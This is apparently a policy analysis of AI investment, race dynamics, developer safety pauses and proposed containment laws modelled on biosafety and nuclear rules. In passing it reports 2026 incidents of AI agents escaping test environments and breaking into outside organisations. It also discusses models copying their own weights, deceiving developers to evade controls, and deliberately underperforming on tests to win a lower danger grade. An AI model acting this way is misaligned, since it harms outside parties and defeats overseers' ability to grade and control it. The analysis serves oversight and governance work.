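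They are making up the difference partly from savings, borrowing and share sales. Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Investors have become nervous, and the four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results.

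Customers are paying for AI. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes demand as "hot" and spending as "monstrous". Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 per cent in a year, to $46 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Customers who had been with the company for a year were spending about nine times as much as before. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents.

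By these figures, Anthropic's sales more than cover the cost of serving customers, and its operating losses come mainly from research. This contradicts the simplest version of the bubble argument, that developers lose money on every sale. But a developer can't skip research, since its customers may leave when a rival releases a better model. Anthropic has to earn back the cost of each new generation of models before the next one makes it obsolete.

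Growth at the suppliers is weaker evidence than it looks that the capital expenditure is wise, because some of Amazon's cloud revenue comes from Anthropic, which has received billions of dollars from Amazon, and Nvidia's sales depend on that expenditure. Payments from customers outside this circle are better evidence. Nearly 12,000 organisations now pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but five customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, and many customers could cut their spending at any time.

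Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by another 52 per cent just to cover its five largest computing deals. Tom's Hardware estimates that those deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, while Anthropic's revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026 is about $68 billion a year. Revenue rose by about 150 per cent between the first and second quarters but by 47 per cent between the second and third. If it kept growing at 47 per cent a quarter, it would cover the deals in a little over three months. At 10 per cent a quarter, that would take just over a year.

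Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money before then. It has $69.8 billion due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the current pace, and it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public. A company with large fixed contracts but less cash and slower growth would be at greater risk.

Even if shareholders lose money on the AI boom, the hardware will remain. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years and its data centres between seven and 40. A developer that survived a crash, or a buyer with no stake in the original investment, might be able to rent enough computing power for a frontier model for much less than it costs today.

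## How the spending bears on containment

Heavy investment makes it more expensive for a developer to stop work and fix a containment problem. It also limits frontier work to a few companies that can afford good containment and whose data centres are too large to hide. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed work on safety grounds, which gives some evidence of what well-funded developers do when caution costs them money.

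### Why caution gets more expensive

Suppose a developer is about to train a new model when an engineer finds that the cluster, a large group of chips working as one machine, has an unintended route to the internet. Closing it and checking for others would take six weeks. The developer has already bought or leased the chips, so it pays for them whether or not they run. The delay would also use up part of the short period before faster chips make these ones not worth using.

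People who buy shares in such a company are paying mostly for future revenue, much of which depends on models it has yet to train. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns them that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Shareholders can also lose patience quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reports that Anthropic's shares closed below their offer price on their fourth day of trading, while investors were asking whether the big AI companies would earn the profits Wall Street expected.

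Delay also helps rivals. By Amodei's account, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up half of a three-month lead. According to Common Dreams, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September, told reporters that even developers who are worried about the technology fear that a competitor could overtake them if they slow down. Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom".

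### The price of six idle weeks

If a cluster costs $50 billion and its owner writes it off evenly over five years, it costs $10 billion a year. Six idle weeks then cost $10 billion × 6/52, or about $1.15 billion. If the owner writes it off over six years, which is how long Alphabet expects its servers to last, six idle weeks cost about $0.96 billion.

The true cost may be much lower, because the chips can do other work, such as serving customers or running smaller experiments. If other work of equal value filled 80 per cent of the cluster's time, the six weeks would cost $230 million. Most containment measures also slow work without stopping it. Checks that took 2 per cent of the cluster's time would cost $200 million a year.

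A lost lead could make the cost much higher. At Anthropic's latest growth rate of 47 per cent a quarter, its revenue next quarter would be $24.9 billion. If a delay pushed the growth curve back by six weeks, that revenue would be about $20.9 billion, a loss of $4 billion. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that all of the growth depends on the delayed model, but existing models would keep selling.

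Developers also have less reason than the public to pay for caution, because an escape would harm people outside the company and a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose six weeks of extra work on containment would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. The expected benefit to the world is $5 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most that amount, so the expected benefit to its shareholders is at most $750 million. If the delay costs the company $1.15 billion, its shareholders are worse off on average, even though the expected benefit to the world is more than four times the cost.

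### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would choose. In the model, n teams each try to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

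A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

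s = µ / (e × n),

or at total safety if that number is above 1. At this point no team can do better by changing its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Every team might prefer that all of them were more careful, but a team that became more careful alone would only be more likely to lose.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas when e is 1 and µ is 2.

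| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

More teams mean more danger here, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the chance of disaster then falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

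Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team that leads by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1 and has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while a team that leads by 1 or more takes every precaution. Frontier developers publish test scores when they release models and are only months apart, so their situation is closer to that of the team leading by 0.1.

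The harmful information in the model is about capability. The model doesn't cover what would happen if teams could see each other's safeguards, so this result doesn't necessarily count against laws that make developers disclose more. A company that reported how well it seals its test environments could reassure its rivals that they need not cut corners to keep up.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the race has one finish line and that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in 2026 agents from several developers caused harm when no one had won. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger remains after its precautions, whereas a real developer may underestimate it. Each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, all teams feel the same enmity, and they choose their precautions once instead of adjusting them during the race. Armstrong and colleagues point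 out that a more elaborate model could relax some of these assumptions.

Amodei disputes that safety only slows a company down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If careful developers attract better staff, some safety practices raise c as well as s. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race toward superintelligence by competing at the frontier, which is a bad trade if the practices they copy are inadequate.

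Money does not appear in the model, but it could affect several of the variables. A developer that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers has more to lose if a rival wins, which works like a higher e. High costs also keep n small. A containment requirement would set a minimum value of s. If the law could reach every team, a minimum of 0.9 would limit the chance of disaster to 10 per cent, and no team would fall behind by complying, because all of them would lose at least 0.9 from their scores.

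### How high costs can help

A $50 billion cluster needs large buildings and a lot of electricity, so nobody can run one in secret for long. If only a few companies can afford such clusters, a regulator can put inspectors in each company and leave thousands of smaller firms alone. Reducing the number of teams from five to two eliminates the danger in the top row of the table and has a smaller benefit in the other rows.

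Rich companies can also pay for containment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, besides setting up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside software with its own. If a programme like this cost $500 million a year, it would take about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. A start-up that had raised $2 billion would spend a quarter of it on one year of the same programme.

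This advantage is also the main objection to such rules. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that a company that has just completed an $81 billion share sale can easily afford testing, evaluators and waiting periods, while a challenger would face the same cost with a fraction of the money. Someone who cares mainly about containment might accept this loss of competition because fewer teams would be racing, but would then depend heavily on those few behaving well.

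The companies whose agents escaped in 2026 were among the richest in the field, so being able to afford good containment did not ensure that they had it. Concentration of spending also doesn't stop someone from running a copied model, which costs far less than training it, or small research firms from renting access to a powerful model and testing it carelessly. Cluster size is a useful guide for inspectors only while the most capable models need the largest clusters.

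### OpenAI's pauses

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training for some models. It cited the recent hacking and evidence that an unreleased model could have dangerous cybersecurity skills, according to Mother Jones. In the same article, Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that companies were not showing a willingness to stop developing models. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to AP's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

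These decisions are evidence that a company can stop alone despite competition. A shelved model earns no revenue, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public the following year. The August pause probably cost the least of the three. Leaving the $50 billion cluster idle for two weeks would cost about $385 million, roughly 1 per cent of OpenAI's total costs in 2025, and OpenAI paused only part of its training.

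However, OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' computers by then, and the press and Congress were watching. The pauses show that OpenAI will make some sacrifice after a known failure. They are little evidence of whether it would make the same sacrifice to prevent a failure nobody had yet seen, as a containment requirement would demand.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has held back models without an incident forcing it to. In the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, it finished training the first Claude and decided to keep testing it internally. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He had wanted to avoid starting a race, but one started anyway. Anthropic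 was still worth more than a trillion dollars four years later, so losing the lead once did not ruin it.

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were rushing to release their own models. He delayed the release anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded the model was less dangerous than they had feared. In 2026, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

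On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. He would extend it if progress by January did not satisfy him. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Moving staff may set back model development more than the delay itself, because those people are no longer building models and Anthropic set no date for their return.

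Anthropic had already disclosed part of what it announced. Its prospectus reported a training delay of more than a month, which Radar Digital covered on 26 October in *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership, and that outsiders cannot check it because they never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the delay had not interrupted its sales.

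Commenting on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, a reader called Archimedes raised a related doubt. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that the staff transfers and security work made the decision more than a delay. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research runs are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The chips are therefore not idle, and the cost is probably closer to the low figures above than the high ones.

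Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its prospectus five weeks earlier, so the price may already have reflected it. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other possible causes of the rise, including speculation about strong November sales and the addition of the shares to global stock indexes that evening, which obliges some funds to buy. The rise therefore does not show that investors reward caution. At most, it shows that a six-week delay did not cause a visible panic.

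These cases don't show caution steadily declining as the sums grow. Anthropic delayed a model for less than a week in 2025 and for about four months in 2026, when far more money was at stake. But there are only a few cases, and they are hard to compare because a late release reduces sales immediately, while a late training run reduces them months later. The latest delay also mainly concerns alignment and theft of the weights. A restricted cluster can help contain a model too, but Anthropic's willingness to protect a valuable asset from thieves is weaker evidence that it would pay to protect outsiders from the model.

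Six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals are a few months behind. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the pace, a company that lost six weeks of a year would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small.

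### Pledges that changed

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. TIME reports that Amodei hoped rivals would make similar commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

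The change follows the logic of the race model, in which only a team with a large lead has time for precautions. It also makes the pledge weakest when the race is closest, which is when the danger is greatest in the model. The November delay shows that Anthropic may still wait when it is not obliged to. Under the old pledge, though, outsiders could have accused it of breaking its word if it had gone ahead without adequate safeguards.

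Anthropic's newest measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work may continue during the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end the wait if it became costly.

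Money also gives developers influence over the rules that would bind them. Bullock, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), says Anthropic has used its power to support exactly one federal bill, a draft from October. By Bullock's account, it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. According to Tech Trenches, the draft defined such harm as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Tech Trenches also reports that an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise the part about state laws. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock doubts this promise and suggests that someone write the strict bill Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

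## The parts of a containment rule, and what law requires so far

Judging by their texts and published summaries, none of the frontier AI laws, agreements and bills described here requires an escape-proof environment, but some contain parts of a containment rule. California requires large developers to follow their own published safety plans, the European Union's code of practice covers models that might copy themselves out of a company, and several bills before the US Congress would let officials block a dangerous model.

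A full rule has to define five things: whom it covers, how to grade the danger, what safeguards each grade requires, who checks the safeguards and who can stop the work. American rules for dangerous microbes and nuclear facilities already define all five, which is why people who want an AI rule keep referring to them.

### How biosafety and nuclear grading work

The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health publish a manual that describes four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and it requires little more than a sink, a door and safe lab practices. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as *Salmonella*. The laboratory restricts access, and staff use ventilated cabinets for any work that might create a spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in, such as the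 tuberculosis bacterium. It adds two sets of self-closing doors and air that flows inward. Level 4 is for microbes such as Ebola, and staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets.

The level depends on the work as well as the microbe. Before an experiment starts, the laboratory assesses how easily the microbe infects people, how ill it makes them, whether a treatment exists and what the staff plan to do with it. Staff can handle some patient samples that may contain tuberculosis at level 2, but growing the bacterium produces far more of it and calls for level 3.

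The manual is only guidance, but federal regulations set legal requirements for the most dangerous microbes and toxins, which American law calls select agents. A laboratory must register before it may hold one, write a safety plan suited to the risk and accept inspections.

The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories. An accident at a category 1 facility could do significant harm beyond the site, one at category 2 would mainly threaten people on the site, and one at category 3 would be dangerous only close by. The operator bases the category on the amount and form of the radioactive material, assuming the safeguards have failed. The department must then approve the operator's written safety analysis before the facility may run.

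Under the same approach, a regulator would grade an AI model by what it could do with an open route to the internet. A better developer network would not lower the grade, because the grade determines how good the network has to be. The same model could need a low grade when it answers written questions and a higher one when testers switch off its refusals and give it hacking tools.

### Whom the rule covers

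Biosafety rules apply to whoever holds a regulated microbe, while AI laws mostly apply to the company that trained the model. A university and a drug company that keep the same select agent must both register, and neither may send it to another laboratory without federal approval.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives the main thresholds. The EU AI Act's safety requirements apply to a company that used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, starts at 10²⁶ operations and puts stricter duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 but requires faster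 incident reports and more detailed safety plans.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, also starts at 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes two higher tiers. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month. It would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million from AI, as well as models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

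Revenue tests can miss a company that sells nothing. The start-up Safe Superintelligence, for example, could train an extremely capable model before it earned $50 million. Under the July bill it would still be a frontier developer, so it would have to publish a report when it deployed a model, and the government could order it to stop. But it would avoid the yearly audit and the outside assessment. The financial test in Anthropic's proposed rules would cover such a company, because a research budget above $1 billion a year meets the test on its own.

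Testing firms are a second gap, since companies such as Irregular and Trajectory Labs can run dangerous tests on models they did not train. A remedy modeled on the select-agent rules would require a developer to confirm that an outside firm had a suitable facility before giving it access to a model with the refusals switched off.

### Grading the danger

At present each company writes its own scale. Anthropic borrowed the idea from biosafety in 2023, when it defined a series of AI Safety Levels. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a plan describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, but the law sets no common scale.

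*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned proposal that circulated in November, would replace the companies' scales with a single government one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Energy Department's laboratories would write the hazard levels with defence, intelligence and health agencies, test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework puts the scale first because without it a regulator would have no basis for setting requirements and an examiner would have nothing to enforce.

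The agencies would have to decide how many levels to create and which safeguards each level requires. Until they did, a developer could not tell from the framework whether a particular hacking test had to run on a network with no outside connection.

Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would also have NIST set the standards. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that these would address several catastrophic dangers, including agents escaping secure testing environments, which is unusually close to containment. However, independent audits would confirm compliance before a model's release, which is late for a danger that arises during testing.

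The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses a single benchmark instead of grades. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the cost comparison given earlier for the rule as a whole, but applying it to each model means that a more useful model could lawfully be more dangerous. Under biosafety rules, by contrast, a laboratory that studies Ebola needs level 4 containment even though its research may save thousands of lives.

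### Whether AI is understood well enough to grade

A microbe's grade is based on records of who caught it and what happened to them, but a new frontier model has no such record, and tests are an unreliable substitute. Critics of grading conclude that officials would be giving precise labels to something nobody can measure.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. It argues that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. The blueprint presents these requirements as a list of duties, but they are steps in a sequence, and somebody has to develop the methods first. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares today's AI to the aeroplanes of the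 1920s, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe. It argues that anyone is unlikely to be able to certify a model as safe.

Biosafety is a fairly good precedent for setting containment levels before the danger is known. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, and nobody knew whether the results might cause new diseases. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that sorted experiments by their guessed danger, assigned four levels of physical containment and temporarily prohibited some experiments. Experience, including results from the contained experiments, then suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed the rules within a few years.

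Grading also requires less evidence than certification. A developer needs some reason to think a model is safe before releasing it, but needs only a rough idea of how much harm it could do to decide where to test it, and can set the first grade too high. Suppose a harmless model spends six weeks under strict checks that take 2 per cent of a $50 billion cluster's time. At the $10 billion yearly cost used earlier, the mistake costs about $23 million. Grading a dangerous model too low could do far more damage, so a new model might start at the grade of the most dangerous existing one, or a step above it, until tests justified a lower grade.

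The comparison fails in one important respect, because a capable model, unlike bacteria, might deliberately do badly on a test to get a lower grade. Grades would therefore have to rest partly on facts that the model cannot easily hide, such as the computing power used to train it and its skill at ordinary programming. A regulator would also need to be slow to lower a grade.

The six-month deadline in the November framework may be too short for all three dangers. Cyberattacks are the easiest to start with, because testers already have hacking challenges with clear results. Loss of control is harder, and agencies might have to assign provisional grades for it for years. The biosafety model doesn't help at the top of the scale, because engineers know how to filter a virus out of the air but have no list of safeguards known to hold a superintelligence. A top grade that reflected this might permit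 no work at all.

### The safeguards for each grade

A biosafety level tells a laboratory what to build. No AI law in force does this for test environments.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models from people inside or outside the company who might change or move them. The developer must then do what it described, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promised to run every hacking test on a sealed network would break the law if it left the network open. But a company that promised only "appropriate isolation" would be much harder to catch, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. The fine is also small for the largest companies, since Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

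The EU's code of practice comes closest to a containment duty. It explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other means. According to Kodama and Chen, each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it will guard against. The goal must cover insider threats, which under the code include a model that copies its own weights out of the company. The signatory must then adopt measures adequate to meet the goal, and these may become stricter as a model's development progresses.

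This duty addresses the kind of escape that would be hardest to reverse. It is less suited to the known incidents of 2026, because an agent can break into an outside organisation while its weights stay on its developer's machines. The code also requires signatories to assess and manage the risk of losing control of a model. That requirement might cover such break-ins, but it largely lets signatories choose their own measures.

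The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have the government set the standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious federal bills. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them. It could also require a stated amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it forbid fully automated AI research. The bill would let a regulator write rules for test environments, but Hashim and colleagues mention no section that requires such rules.

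A narrower bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such guidelines might have helped Hugging Face find out sooner whose agent had attacked it, but they would not keep an agent inside its test environment.

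### Who checks

The federal government inspects laboratories that hold select agents, and its Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, where they see the work every day.

AI laws rely more on visits and paperwork. The EU code calls for outside evaluators to examine most new frontier models and recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. They should also have the computing power they need and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few safeguards. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. A yearly audit can show whether a company has a procedure for sealing its test environments. It is much less likely to find a single misconfigured environment, and Anthropic alone had 141,006 runs to review.

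A company can pass a compliance audit while following a poor plan. Under the July FRONTIER Act, every large developer would have a yearly audit of whether it had kept to its plan, and very large developers would also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the plan was good enough. That organisation could see unredacted material at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

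However, the developer would choose the organisation, and an assessor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on whether the assessors were independent. Anthropic's draft has a similar weakness. It would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

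The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and public deployment. The unsigned November framework would start earlier. Its examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review the safeguards while a model was being built. The framework compares them to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. Either group could inspect a test environment just before the test, but they would need enough skill to recognise a bad one, and the companies already compete to hire people with that skill.

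Inspectors also learn from incident reports, and the deadlines for filing them vary. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. RAISE allows 72 hours. The EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than its deadlines. California requires developers to report catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. If an agent broke into an outside company and hurt nobody, the law would apply only if the agent had also deceived its developer. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count. The July FRONTIER Act lists loss of control without requiring an injury. Its revision would expand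 incident reporting further, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Who can stop the work

In July 2019 the CDC ordered the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick to halt its research on select agents and withdrew the permission the laboratory needed for that work. Nobody had fallen ill, but inspectors had found problems, including with how the laboratory decontaminated waste water. Some research resumed that November after the Army made repairs.

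Most AI proposals instead let a developer proceed unless the government can show a danger, and several bills set a high threshold for doing so. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it.

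This power covers unreleased models, so it is more useful for containment than a power over sales. But it probably would not have applied to a badly sealed test in the spring of 2026, because a misconfigured network is not in itself an imminent catastrophe. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

Violating such an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. Leaving a $50 billion cluster idle would cost its owner about $27 million a day, so ignoring the order would be cheaper than obeying it if the fine were the only penalty. If other work filled 80 per cent of the cluster's time, obeying would cost about $5.5 million a day, less than the maximum fine. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which probably matters more to an executive than the fine or the cost of obeying.

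The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model, but only after the model had caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or after a loss-of-control event. Such an event could plausibly include an agent leaving its test environment.

Anthropic's draft would make it hardest to stop a model. Among federal agencies, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the risk was imminent. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Bullock, the LawAI researcher, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker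 than the FRONTIER Act. A court hearing would protect a company from an official with a grudge. That concern is real, because in June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks without any statute written for the purpose.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to the biosafety position because it would create a licensing system that required developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

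California's SB 53 relies on fines. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that power covers models on the market, so a company that used a model only in its own research would have nothing to withdraw. The recommendations that California's governor released in November would go beyond fines. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, they include an emergency power for the state to shut a model down, kill switches that a company's own AI systems cannot disable, and a limit on the computing power a company may devote to having AI systems do AI research. None of these recommendations is law, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December.

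### Voluntary measures in the United States

The Trump administration has preferred agreements. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed in the first week of June 2026, invites developers to submit frontier models to the government for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The review happens before release and focuses on cybersecurity. Semafor reports that the White House does not plan to publish details of how it evaluates models. Some secrecy is sensible because a published test of hacking ability could help hackers, but without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers ask where and how the company tested the model.

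On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor might well examine a company's test environments, but the accord would not oblige the company to stop using them if the auditor found them inadequate.

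### Shared facilities

Two proposals would take control of isolated testing away from AI companies. One is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework that she has not yet turned into a bill. It would require every AI company to hold a public charter, as banks do. Companies would have to show that high-risk systems are safe in isolated government testing facilities and win federal approval before releasing them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). They would also have to maintain shutdown systems that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order.

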